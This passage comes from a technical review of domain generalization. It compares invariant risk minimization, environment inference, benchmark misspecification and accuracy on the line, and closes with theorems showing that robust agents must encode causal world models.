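Finding all the invariant predictors may still not be enough. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two features that each predict the label in the same way in every environment. Using the first gives a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while using the second gives a loss between about 0.46 and 0.50, depending on the environment. If the second does slightly better in the training environments, IRM selects it, even though its worst-case loss is higher.

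### Where IRM has the advantage

These failures don't show that ERM is just as good. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how much data ERM and IRM need and what they converge to.

Under covariate shift, where the label has the same relation to the full set of features in every environment, the two methods converge to the same predictor, and neither has an advantage. For a large set of candidate models, the sample sizes in their guarantees differ by an amount that doesn't grow with the number of candidates.

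The methods give different results when a hidden confounder or an effect of the label makes a feature spuriously predictive. ERM keeps using that feature even with unlimited data; in the worked example, it kept a weight of 0.94 on the symptom. Ahuja and colleagues prove that a version of IRMv1 with a small tolerance ε in its constraint comes within about √ε of the desired weights with a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². Halving the distance therefore takes about 16 times as much data.

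This guarantee is compatible with the IRM failures described above because its assumptions exclude those cases. It assumes that the environments are diverse enough, a condition that five environments with 100 environmental features would violate. It assumes that the noise in the label is independent of the causes, which excludes Kamath's two-bit example, where the noise flips the label's sign. It also excludes predictors with weights close to zero. The label may be a polynomial function of its causes, but the mixing of causes and other features must be linear, so the theorem doesn't cover the nonlinear mixing in Rosenfeld's construction.

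The main obstacle is again the number of environments required, which grows in proportion to n^p for a polynomial of degree p in n inputs. Ignoring constants, a cubic relation in ten inputs would require about a thousand environments.

Ahuja and colleagues tested the predictions on four versions of Colored MNIST with up to 60,000 training images. In all four, the link between color and label reversed in the test environment. IRM and ERM did about equally well when the link came only from covariate shift, created by selecting which images to include. IRM did better in the other three, where color was an effect of the label, shared a hidden cause with it, or both. In the version with only a hidden cause, however, IRM was still wrong 45% of the time, compared with 70% for ERM and 50% for random guessing.

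### Where environments come from

The theorems take the environments as given. In practice, environments are usually defined by whatever someone happened to record, such as the user, continent or year. Ten years of records from five hospitals could be divided into 5 environments or 50. The finer division helps only if the spurious correlations change from year to year, and it leaves fewer examples in each environment.

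Even many environments may not be enough to predict how the next one will differ. Kamath and colleagues describe a family of environments that varies continuously with a number between 0 and 1. A learner could see every environment below 0.25 and still accept predictors that fail above it. But almost any two environments are enough to identify the invariant predictors if the features and labels take finitely many values and their probabilities are an analytic function of that number. An analytic function is one that a power series describes, so its values on any small interval determine the rest. This is why two environments were enough to identify every invariant predictor in the two-bit example. Differences among real hospitals are unlikely to follow a single formula of this kind.

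Random sampling is a more realistic basis for a guarantee. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, 2025) assumes that the training environments are drawn independently from a family of environments, and studies how many the learner needs to do reasonably well throughout that family. The number depends on the model class's domain shattering dimension. This is closely tied to h, the measure of flexibility in the standard guarantee for ERM, and every class that is learnable in the ordinary sense is also learnable in this setting. The learner does not have to identify the invariant features, because it only needs a tolerable error in every environment. However, the sampling assumption does not hold for a hospital that trains on its partners' data, since those partners are not a random sample of the world's hospitals.

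Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, add that users with few environments can't verify the conditions that would guarantee success, such as training data that cover every combination of causal and spurious factors. They distinguish these from necessary conditions, which any successful method must meet, such as being optimal in all the training environments and keeping all the information about the invariant features. In their analysis, methods that penalize instability can violate the necessary conditions, which may explain why these methods often fail to beat ERM.

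#### Inferring environments without labels

Many datasets don't record where each example came from. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) proposes EIIL, a method that infers environments from the data. It trains an ordinary model, finds the division of the data under which that model most violates invariance, and then runs an invariance method on the resulting environments. If the ordinary model relies on color, the division should separate the images in which color is misleading from the rest.

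Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that no method can do this reliably without further assumptions. Their example has two possible explanations for the same pooled data, in which shape matches the label 75% of the time and color 85%:

| | Shape matches label | Color matches label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape is invariant | 75% in both environments | 80% in one, 90% in the other |
| Color is invariant | 80% in one, 70% in the other | 85% in both environments |

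With equal amounts of data from each environment, any given combination of shape, color and label is equally common under both explanations. A learner that sees only the pooled data must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and it will be wrong in one. Lin and colleagues prove that pooled data always allow a second explanation of this kind if the spurious features are related to the label.

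A second version of Colored MNIST, called MCOLOR, was made to test how this affects actual methods. In MCOLOR, color is the invariant feature. In both datasets, the unstable feature matches the label in only 10% of test examples.

| Method | Environment labels | Colored MNIST, test accuracy | MCOLOR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the invariant feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
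| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL matches IRM on Colored MNIST because its implicit assumption, that an ordinary model will rely on the spurious feature, is true there. On MCOLOR, the ordinary model relies mostly on the invariant feature, so EIIL learns to avoid that feature and does far worse than ERM. IRM succeeds on both datasets because it uses environment labels, which distinguish the two cases.

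The same problem arises with graphs such as molecules, where the aim is to find the part of the graph that determines the label. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives an example with two environments. The invariant part is misleading 20% of the time in both, while a spurious part is misleading 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. In the pooled data, both parts are misleading 20% of the time, so they cannot be told apart. In the paper's experiments, two methods that infer environments failed to recover the right ones and did worse than ERM.

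A partial record of where the examples came from may be enough to identify invariant features. ZIN, a method proposed by Lin and colleagues, uses information such as the time or place at which each example was collected. One part of the method uses only this information to divide the examples, looking for the division under which the current predictor appears least stable. The other part looks for features that remain stable under that division. Lin and colleagues give conditions under which this identifies the invariant features, and report results comparable to those of IRM with the true environment labels. The user still has to supply information that tracks changes in the spurious correlations. For example, the date on each X-ray does not help if the relevant difference was between two scanners in use at the same time.

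### A few labels from the new environment

If the training environments don't determine which set of features is invariant, a few labels from the new environment can help choose among the candidate sets. Kostin and colleagues proved this for linear regression. Their procedure fits a predictor to each candidate set on the plentiful training data, then uses the new labels to decide which predictors to trust.

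Their toy example has two causes, X1 and X2, and two symptoms, X3 and X4. The label is the sum of the causes plus noise, each symptom is the label plus noise, and every noise term has variance 1. In the new environment, X1, X2 and X3 each receive an extra shift of size t, while the mechanism for X4 stays the same. The squared errors there are:

| Shift t | X1, X2 | X1, X2, X4 | All four features |
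|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 11.4 |

The full set is best for small shifts, and the causes plus the stable symptom are best when t exceeds about 1.2. Training data alone may not reveal either fact. Suppose the training environments differ only by a shift in X1. Every set that contains X1 has a stable relation to the label, so all eight such sets pass an invariance test. Invariant causal prediction returns their intersection, X1 alone, which does badly when X2 shifts. IRM and V-REx return the same predictor as ERM, because the predictor that uses all four features is already invariant across these environments.

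With target labels, the procedure works as follows:

1. Split the target examples in half, and fit an ordinary regression to the first half.
2. Discard any candidate whose predictions are too far from this regression's. If none survive, use the regression.
3. On the second half, combine the surviving candidates into a weighted average that favors the more accurate ones.
4. Discard candidates too far from the average, and repeat step 3 until the list stops shrinking.

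The first two steps ensure that the result is never much worse than ignoring the training data altogether. The later steps find a predictor about as good as the best candidate if the others' errors exceed its error by at least roughly

log(number of surviving candidates) / n

#### The limit on what labels can reveal

With 100 labels, and ignoring constants, the required difference is about 0.007 for two candidates and 0.07 for all 1,024 subsets of ten features. Causal knowledge that shortens the list of candidates therefore reduces the number of labels needed, but only logarithmically.

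A matching lower bound shows that no method can avoid this requirement. Suppose there are only two candidates, whose errors differ by Δ, and unlimited training data. If n is below some constant times 1/Δ, then in the worst case any method that picks one candidate has a substantial chance of picking the worse one, and any method that blends them has a substantial chance of an excess error of at least Δ/8. To see roughly why, suppose one candidate is nearly perfect and Δ is 0.04, so that their predictions typically differ by about 0.2. If the label noise has a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 25 labels, or 1/Δ, to bring the standard error of an average down to 0.2. Kostin and colleagues prove the lower bound only for two candidates, so whether the logarithm is necessary for longer lists remains open.

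When the differences are large enough, the procedure can need substantially fewer target labels than ordinary regression. Ordinary regression on d features needs on the order of d/ε labels to come within ε of the lowest possible error. If one candidate is already that close, the procedure needs only about d labels, up to a logarithmic factor, however small ε is. For 20 features and ε = 0.01, ordinary regression needs thousands of labels, while the procedure needs perhaps a hundred.

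Large shifts make the choice easier because they make unstable candidates easier to detect. In linear models, an unstable candidate's extra error grows with the square of the shift size t, so the number of labels needed to reject it falls as 1/t², down to a fixed minimum. In simulations of the toy example, four labels were too few to reject the bad candidates at intermediate shifts, and eight worked much better. At large shifts, the procedure succeeded with either number, even when its list contained every possible subset.

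#### Tests on real data

Kostin and colleagues tested the procedure on sensor readings from the light tunnel, predicting one light sensor's reading from eight other variables. They trained on three environments with 10,000 examples each and tested on a new environment with a strong shift. Ordinary regression on the training data had the highest error there, followed by anchor regression and invariant causal prediction. The new procedure had a low error with only a few target labels. With more labels, it did better than picking the candidate with the lowest error.

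In a second test, models predicted the lamp's brightness from images, using features from CLIP. ERM, IRM and a method that minimizes the largest training error all did badly in the new environment and learned very similar predictors. Kostin and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's flexible features and a lack of diversity in the training environments. Their own procedure chose from 21 predictors, produced by running the three methods on every combination of the three training environments. It was the only method tested that successfully moved from the best of these predictors to one fitted on the target data as the number of labels grew.

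The third test used the activity of ten genes in human cells, with one gene's activity as the label. Invariant causal prediction accepted none of the 512 subsets of the other nine genes, probably because many unrecorded genes act as confounders. The procedure therefore had to start from all 512 subsets, as it would with no causal knowledge.

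## Do the benchmarks contain the shifts that causal methods address?

Even a method that correctly identified the invariant features would gain nothing on a benchmark where the features it discards still predict well. Defenders of causal methods argue that most standard benchmarks are like this. If they are right, the success of ordinary training (ERM) on DomainBed and TableShift is weak evidence about how causal methods would perform when a correlation does break down.

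### Accuracy on the line

Much of the argument concerns accuracy on the line, the tendency of models that do well on the old data to do well on the new data too. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) reported this pattern in *Accuracy on the Line* for shifts that included variants of ImageNet, satellite images and camera-trap photographs. It held across architectures, hyperparameters, training set sizes and training times. It was weaker in some cases, such as Camelyon17, where models look for tumors in tissue images from several hospitals.

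The relation is close to a straight line after a transformation Φ⁻¹ that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For some constant a and small ε, every model f satisfies

|Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy of f) − a · Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy of f)| ≤ ε

If a is positive, better models on the old data are also better on the new data. If a is negative, they are worse.

A harmful spurious correlation should produce a negative correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy across models. In the training images of Colored MNIST, shape matches the label 75% of the time and color about 85%. A model that classifies a fraction q of the images by color and the rest by shape has an in-distribution accuracy of 75 + 10q percent. In the test environment, where color matches the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy is 75 − 65q percent. Across such models, each additional point of in-distribution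 accuracy comes with a loss of 6.5 points in the test environment. If such features were common in real data, plots of out-of-distribution against in-distribution accuracy for real models should slope downward, but they rarely do.

But real models also differ in general skill. A badly trained network reads digits poorly in every environment, so the slope depends on which models a study compares. A study that includes many badly trained networks can find an upward slope even if relying on color does harm.

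Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed cases where OOD accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises because they sampled too narrow a range of models. They retrained the last layer of ten networks already trained on Camelyon17, 100 times per network, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data. For most networks, longer retraining raised in-distribution accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy.

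To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues also trained classifiers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed the members of each group to rely on different features. Among these classifiers, OOD accuracy first rose with in-distribution accuracy and then fell. The downward trend disappeared when they plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and combined all ten networks on one graph. This left a vertical band of models with similar in-distribution accuracy and very different OOD accuracy, as an earlier study had reported.

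Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations on four of five other datasets. One was Waterbirds, whose designers deliberately reversed the link between bird and background. Another contains abstracts of scientific preprints, which models sort into 172 subjects. Its training and test data come from different periods. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how common such cases are.

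These results also matter for DomainBed's main comparison, which kept the networks with the highest in-distribution accuracy. If that accuracy is inversely correlated with accuracy in the new environment, this rule discards the networks that do best there, so a study that uses it can't show how well they would have done.

Noise may cause some inverse correlations. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can turn the correlation negative, which is consistent with Qiao and Low's finding that label noise makes ERM more likely to rely on a spurious feature.

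### What a benchmark must contain

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy on the line, a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy, reveals a fault in the benchmarks rather than showing that spurious correlations seldom do harm. They call a benchmark misspecified if its shifts don't change spurious correlations enough to hurt the models that use them. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives the condition for a reliable test. In the new environment, the correlation between the non-causal features and the label must either reverse or become much weaker relative to the noise. Benchmarks that meet this condition do not show accuracy on the line.

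A small weakening is not enough. On Colored MNIST, the slope turns negative only when color becomes less reliable than shape.

The training environments must also not contain the reversal used in the test. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes versions of Colored MNIST with an extra environment. Accuracy in the worst environment came much closer to the median when the link between color and label was reversed in the extra environment too, but a large gap remained when the extra environment had the usual link.

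Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, the benchmark of real distribution shifts. According to Stanford HAI, many commonly used image datasets failed the check because they showed accuracy on the line. For example, the correlation across models is 0.81 for PACS and 0.89 for Terra Incognita with one camera location held out.

PACS is probably a poor test of causal methods because of the kind of shift it contains. *OoD-Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, in which environments have different kinds of features, from correlation shift, in which the link between a feature and the label changes. A model trained on the photographs, paintings and cartoons in PACS and tested on its sketches faces mainly diversity shift. The features that helped in training need not become misleading, so a method that removes misleading features has little to remove.

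Colored MNIST passes when the reversed environment is held out, and Waterbirds has a similar reversal. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues also found that spurious correlations are a concern in Civil Comments, a dataset of about two million news-site comments that models classify as toxic or not. For future benchmarks, the ICLR 2026 version of their paper recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change correlations in real data.

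Camelyon17 is harder to classify. Teney and colleagues found an inverse correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy among models that shared a pretrained network, but a later study of 944 more varied models found a positive one. Accuracy on the line is therefore an imperfect test of a benchmark, because it can show that one collection of models did not suffer from spurious correlations overall when a different collection might have.

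Stanford HAI gives a medical example of a failure that a misspecified benchmark could miss. In one dataset, X-rays of collapsed lungs often show a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model can score well by detecting the tube, but it may then miss untreated patients. Testing the model at a second hospital would not expose this failure if most of that hospital's X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed tubes.

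### Subsets where better models do worse

A test set can also contain harmful shifts that its average hides. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, present a method called OODSelect for finding them:

1. Train a large and varied collection of models on the usual training environments, and measure the in-distribution accuracy of each.
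2. Record which models classify each OOD example correctly.
3. Choose a subset size S, and search for the S examples that give the lowest correlation between the models' in-distribution accuracy and their accuracy on the subset.
4. Measure the correlation again with models that played no part in the search.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. The search therefore gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimize

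correlation + λ · (S − sum of the weights)²

The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size. The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | OOD examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Civil Comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
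| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The chest X-ray models were trained on four collections of images to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, then tested on a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 across all the test images but −0.60 across the 55,000 selected images. Models that performed better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged central chest area. The selected group also differed significantly from the full set in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. Some of the differences were modest, though. For example, "other" pleural conditions were reported for 68% of the selected group and 61% of the full set.

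In Terra Incognita, the selected photographs of bobcats include partly hidden animals and infrared shots. The excluded ones tend to look like the training pictures, with the animal centered and in daylight.

#### Does the search build in the result?

OODSelect searches for a negative correlation, so finding one among the models used in the search would prove little. A negative correlation among held-out models is better evidence, because no subset would show one consistently in new models if every example became easier as models improved. The correlation was also negative when the held-out models had different types of architecture from those used in the search, although its strength changed.

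The method also does not simply pick difficult examples. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, and random subsets had a strong positive one. The images least similar to the training data, as measured by CLIP, did not show the negative correlations either.

However, a subset on which better models do worse on average can include many examples on which they do no worse. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images. A strong model is 50 percentage points more accurate than a weak one on 200 of them, equally accurate on 700, and 10 points less accurate on the other 100. Its overall accuracy is 9 points higher. If we remove the 200 images on which it improved, it is about 1 point worse on the remaining 800. We could then say that the better model does worse on 80% of the test set, although it does worse on only 10% of the images.

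A correlation also measures how consistent a trend is, not how large. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers behind OODSelect, as saying that the model that performs best on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. The correlations alone don't establish this, because a correlation of −0.3 across thousands of models is compatible with the best model being about average on the subset.

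Mislabeled examples could produce the same pattern. If a record wrongly lists a sick patient as healthy, a better model is more likely to detect the disease and be marked wrong. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues cite the near-zero correlation among the most misclassified examples as evidence that general difficulty, including uniform label noise, does not explain the pattern. But those examples could include both mislabeled images, on which better models score worse, and hard ones, on which they score better, and the two effects could cancel out.

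Their tests of vision-language models are more informative. These models classified the images without training on the benchmark, and those that were more accurate on the original environments also tended to be more accurate on the selected examples, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. If mislabeling were the main explanation for the reversal, better vision-language models should have scored worse on these examples too. The results therefore suggest that the reversal is related to what the other models learned from the training environments.

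Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that vision-language models are robust to spurious correlations. The researchers had not trained these models on the environment that either set of images came from, so both sets may have been out of distribution for the models, or both may have been in their pretraining data.

### Which features changed in the tables?

A similar question arises for the tabular data, because Nastl and Hardt found that models using all the features did better in new domains than models using only the causal ones. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the label changed between domains. They chose income, public health insurance coverage and voting, the three prediction tasks in which causal models lagged furthest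 behind.

Nastl and Hardt had classed many of the features that changed most as causal or arguably causal. These included place of birth and race in the income task, and age, difficulty remembering, difficulty seeing and personal income in the insurance task. Many of the non-causal features changed little or not at all, so it is unsurprising that models did better with them.

Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either some of the causal labels are wrong or there are unmeasured confounders. The pattern could also arise if the set of causes is incomplete. In the earlier example of 40-year-olds, the chance of a high income given age alone differed between states because working hours did. Age can therefore be a cause of income and still have an unstable relation to it when the model leaves out hours.

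They also ran a simulation to show when causal features should win. The label is

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise with variance 1

Here x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features, a and b are fixed weights, and s controls the relation between r and the label. Machlanski and colleagues trained linear regressions with s = 1, then tested them in one environment with s = 1 and another with s = −1. The model with all the features performed best when s was 1, and the model with only x performed best when s was −1.

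We can work out the errors if x and r are independent and have mean zero. Let V be the variance of b·r. With enough training data, the squared errors are:

all features: 1 + (1 − s)²V
x only: 1 + s²V

When V is 1 and s stays at 1, the model that uses all the features has an error of 1, and the causal model, which uses only x, has an error of 2. If s becomes −1, the first model's error rises to 5 and the causal model's stays at 2. The causal model has the lower error whenever s is below ½, so it can do better even if the relation weakens without reversing.

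This simulation shows the advantage of using stable features, whether or not they are causes. If the equation describes how the label arises, the features in r are causes too, and s changes the label's mechanism. If s had multiplied x instead, dropping the "causal" feature would have worked better in the same experiment.

The simulation is consistent with Nastl and Hardt, who also found that causal features performed better in simulations with strong enough shifts. Machlanski and colleagues argue that the real datasets did not meet the conditions under which causal theory predicts an advantage. This weakens Nastl and Hardt's study as evidence against the theory. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants to use the theory, because careful researchers chose features that seemed causal and many of them turned out to be unstable.

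### Hidden confounders and their proxies

In *When Shift Happens*, also presented at ICLR in 2026, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues argue that apparent causes are less stable than other features because of hidden confounders. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps, much as workplace dust complicated the link between smoking and cancer.

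Features that are neither causes nor effects of the label can help by acting as proxies for the confounder. To see how, take an example with a hidden confounder U and a proxy Z:

U := noise with variance 1
X := U + noise with variance 1
Y := X + U + noise with variance 1
Z := U + noise with variance 1

Z has no effect on Y, so a model restricted to causes of Y would leave it out. But Z carries information about U, which does affect Y. The table gives the squared errors of four predictors after training on these data. The second column of errors is for a new environment where the average of U is 4 higher, and the third is for the case where someone sets X to 4 regardless of U.

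| Predictor | No shift | U rises by 4 | X set to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True causal effect of X only | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Regression on X | 1.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Regression on X and Z | 1.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Regression on X and U | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When U shifts, the true causal effect gives the worst predictions because it does not use the information X carries about U. Ordinary regression on X does better, and adding the proxy helps further. When someone intervenes on X, the causal predictor beats both of these regressions. The worst-case theorem for causal prediction covers interventions like this one. If most real shifts are changes in hidden confounders, the theorem does not cover them.

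A shift in the confounder U can make a model learn a relation with the wrong sign. In one of Reddy and colleagues' simulations, the label rises with X within every environment, but environments with a higher average X have lower labels. A regression on the pooled data finds that the label falls as X rises. IRM, V-REx, and group DRO (which minimizes the error in the worst training group) behaved similarly. Adding summary statistics for each environment, such as the mean of X, recovered the correct direction because they carry information about U. An additional proxy improved the predictions further.

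Reddy and colleagues therefore recommend learning how the relation differs between environments, which is nearly the opposite of IRM's approach of learning one relation for all of them.

#### Results by method and feature set

They tested five methods on tabular datasets from TableShift, using Nastl and Hardt's groups of features. The table shows average accuracy in the new domains. XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, and the neural network both use ordinary training.

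| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Adding the arguably causal features improved every method by between 2 and 7 points. Adding the remaining features made much less difference, helping XGBoost and IRM but slightly hurting the other three. Most of the improvement therefore came from features that plausibly affect the label, so the simplest explanation is that the strictly causal sets left out important causes. Proxies for hidden confounders may have contributed, but these averages are only weak evidence of that.

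With all the features, IRM scored 12 points below XGBoost. The comparison disadvantages IRM because the figures average over five random hyperparameter choices, and invariance penalties are especially sensitive to tuning.

Reddy and colleagues also tried to measure the shifts directly. They estimated how much information the environment provides about the label once the features are known, which should be zero if the relation between features and label is stable. For seven of eight datasets, the estimate was about 2. But a yes-or-no label contains at most 1 bit of information, so these estimates must be too high.

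Even accurate estimates would not show that hidden confounders are responsible, since a change in the label's mechanism can have the same effect. Reddy and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-4o, to suggest possible confounders. Their hidden-confounder explanation is plausible, and the simulations show that it could produce the observed pattern, but the real datasets don't include the variables needed to confirm it.

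### Are harmful shifts common enough to matter?

Skeptics can accept these criticisms of the benchmarks and reply that users face natural shifts, not ones designed to defeat ERM. If correlations seldom reverse when a model moves to a new hospital or state, benchmarks without reversals are realistic. Choosing only benchmarks without accuracy on the line would also favor causal methods, because it would exclude many cases in which ERM works well.

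On Colored MNIST, a model that uses color has a higher average accuracy than one that uses shape unless the correlation between color and label is reversed in more than about 13% of environments. A hospital that cares about average accuracy could reasonably accept a risk of reversal below that level, but one that needs to avoid disasters might not.

Medicine is a good place to look for harmful shifts because hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and treatments. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud et al., 2021) compared ERM with seven specialized methods, including IRM and V-REx, on intensive-care records from four regions and chest X-rays from four sites. On the unmodified X-rays, no specialized method consistently and significantly outperformed ERM.

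They then added artificial shifts to see what it would take for the specialized methods to win. In one design, they gave the model an extra yes-or-no feature, which they made by copying the label and flipping it with a different probability in each environment. The feature matched the label as follows:

| Strength of the correlation | Three training environments | Validation environment | Test environment |
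|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100%, 90%, 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Moderate | 80%, 70%, 60% | 50% | 10% |
| None on average | 60%, 50%, 40% | 50% | 10% |

In the last version, the feature is useless on average in training, so relying on it does little to reduce ERM's training loss. In the first, it predicts the label very well in training but is almost perfectly misleading at test time. Zhang and colleagues also created shifts by adding noise related to the label and by sampling patients unevenly. In the realistic scenarios, some specialized methods did slightly better than ERM, but only when the spurious correlation was strong.

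These results support the skeptics' view that specialized methods seldom have an advantage on ordinary hospital data. They also weaken the claim that better benchmarks would show the value of those methods. If misspecified tests were the whole problem, adding a harmful correlation should have produced large gains, but the gains were limited. The results for Camelyon17 are consistent with this. Teney and colleagues found that some models could trade in-distribution accuracy for OOD accuracy there, but Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier test in which two specialized methods scored more than 10 points below ERM.

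The specialized methods didn't protect particular groups of patients either. When Zhang and colleagues sampled the data so that the disease was more common in one sex than the other, none of the methods produced a fairer model than ERM without lowering overall performance.

But four regions and four X-ray sites are a small sample of the places that might use a model, and their existing records can't show what happens when medical practice changes. The chest-tube model could do well at all four sites and still fail if a hospital started using it to screen patients before treatment. To test for that failure, researchers would need X-rays taken before anyone inserted a tube, and would have to report accuracy on those patients separately.

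## Does large-scale training produce causal knowledge?

Advocates of scale can accept that harmful shifts exist and still reject causal methods, arguing that a large model with enough varied data will learn what causes what without an invariance penalty or a causal graph. People often conflate the claim that a robust model must have causal knowledge with the claim that a model can gain such knowledge only through methods designed to find it. A theorem now supports the first claim but does not settle the second.

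### What a robust agent has to know

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision to maximize its utility, a number measuring how good the outcome is. The outcome also depends on other variables, which follow a causal graph and might be hidden from the agent. Someone intervenes on these variables and tells the agent what the intervention was, but the agent can't retrain. Its regret is the gap between the expected utility of its decision and that of the best possible decision under the same intervention. A regret bound of δ means that regret is at most δ under every intervention.

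In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has received a drug that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor can't try out random treatments, so to make good decisions from the first day, the doctor must know how the drug affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has zero regret under a large enough set of interventions, its decisions determine the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. If the regret is small but not zero, with upper bound δ, the agent's decisions can be used to recover an approximate graph, with errors that grow in proportion to δ. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make decisions with low regret.

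The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a doctor decides whether to scan patients for lung cancer. A scan gains 3 units of utility if the patient has cancer and loses 1 unit if not. An observer who knows these utilities can then question the doctor as follows:

1. Say that everyone in the population has been made to smoke. The doctor decides not to scan.
2. Say that everyone has been given cancer. The doctor decides to scan.
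3. Say that each patient comes from the first population with probability q and from the second otherwise. Raise q from 0 to 1, and note where the doctor stops scanning.

Let p be the probability of cancer if everyone smokes. The expected gain from a scan is q(4p − 1) + 3(1 − q), which is zero when

q = 3 / (4(1 − p))

If the doctor stops scanning at q = 0.833, p must be 10%. If the doctor stops at q = 0.758 when the observer repeats the questions for a population in which nobody smokes, the probability of cancer there is 1%. The doctor's decisions therefore imply that smoking causes cancer. If a gene caused both smoking and cancer, and smoking had no effect on cancer, the doctor would stop at the same q both times.

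The observer learns less from a less careful doctor. With a regret of up to 0.1, the doctor could stop scanning a little too early or too late, and the observer's estimates could be anywhere from 7% to 13% for smokers and from 0% to 4% for nonsmokers. These ranges don't overlap, so the observer can still tell that smoking has an effect. With a regret of up to 0.3, the ranges are 0% to 18% and 0% to 10%, and the observer can no longer be sure that the doctor's decisions reflect any effect.

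### What the theorem assumes

The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, which few real models have to do. Nastl and Hardt explain their results with a case where only the mix of people changes between environments. One predictor is then best everywhere, and it needs no information about causal direction. Richens and Everitt expect an agent robust to fewer shifts to have some causal knowledge, but less than the full graph.

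The theorem also requires that the best decision depend on the environment, and it excludes some finely balanced cases in which a variable has no effect on expected utility. The original proof assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the rest of the environment, so it does not cover most robots. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version without that assumption.

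An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents have to detect a change through their own senses, whereas the agent in Richens and Everitt's analysis is told about it directly. Richens and Everitt answer that adapting to an unknown shift is at least as hard as adapting to a known one, so it requires at least the same knowledge. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that are not told their situation and have to work it out from their own experience.

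The post's more basic objection is that the theorem concerns only behavior. An observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's answers, but the agent may not have anything like a causal model inside it or consult one when it decides. This is a good reason for care with the phrase "world model". The objection matters less for distribution shift, where the aim is to make the right decisions.

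The theorem also gives only limited support to invariant prediction, because its agent adapts its decisions to each environment, while an invariant predictor applies the same rule in all of them. In the worked example with s = 10, the predictor that uses only the cause has a regret of about 9 when the symptom is reliable. An agent with low regret would use the symptom where it is reliable and ignore it after learning that it no longer is. This behavior is closer to Pearl and Bareinboim's use of a known graph than to a rule that always discards the symptom.

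### New goals and new environments

A large model's most obvious strength is that it can do many different tasks. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study what this implies for an agent that stays in one environment but receives many goals, some of which require a long sequence of steps. They prove that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can estimate the environment's transition probabilities, the chance that a given action in one state leads to another.

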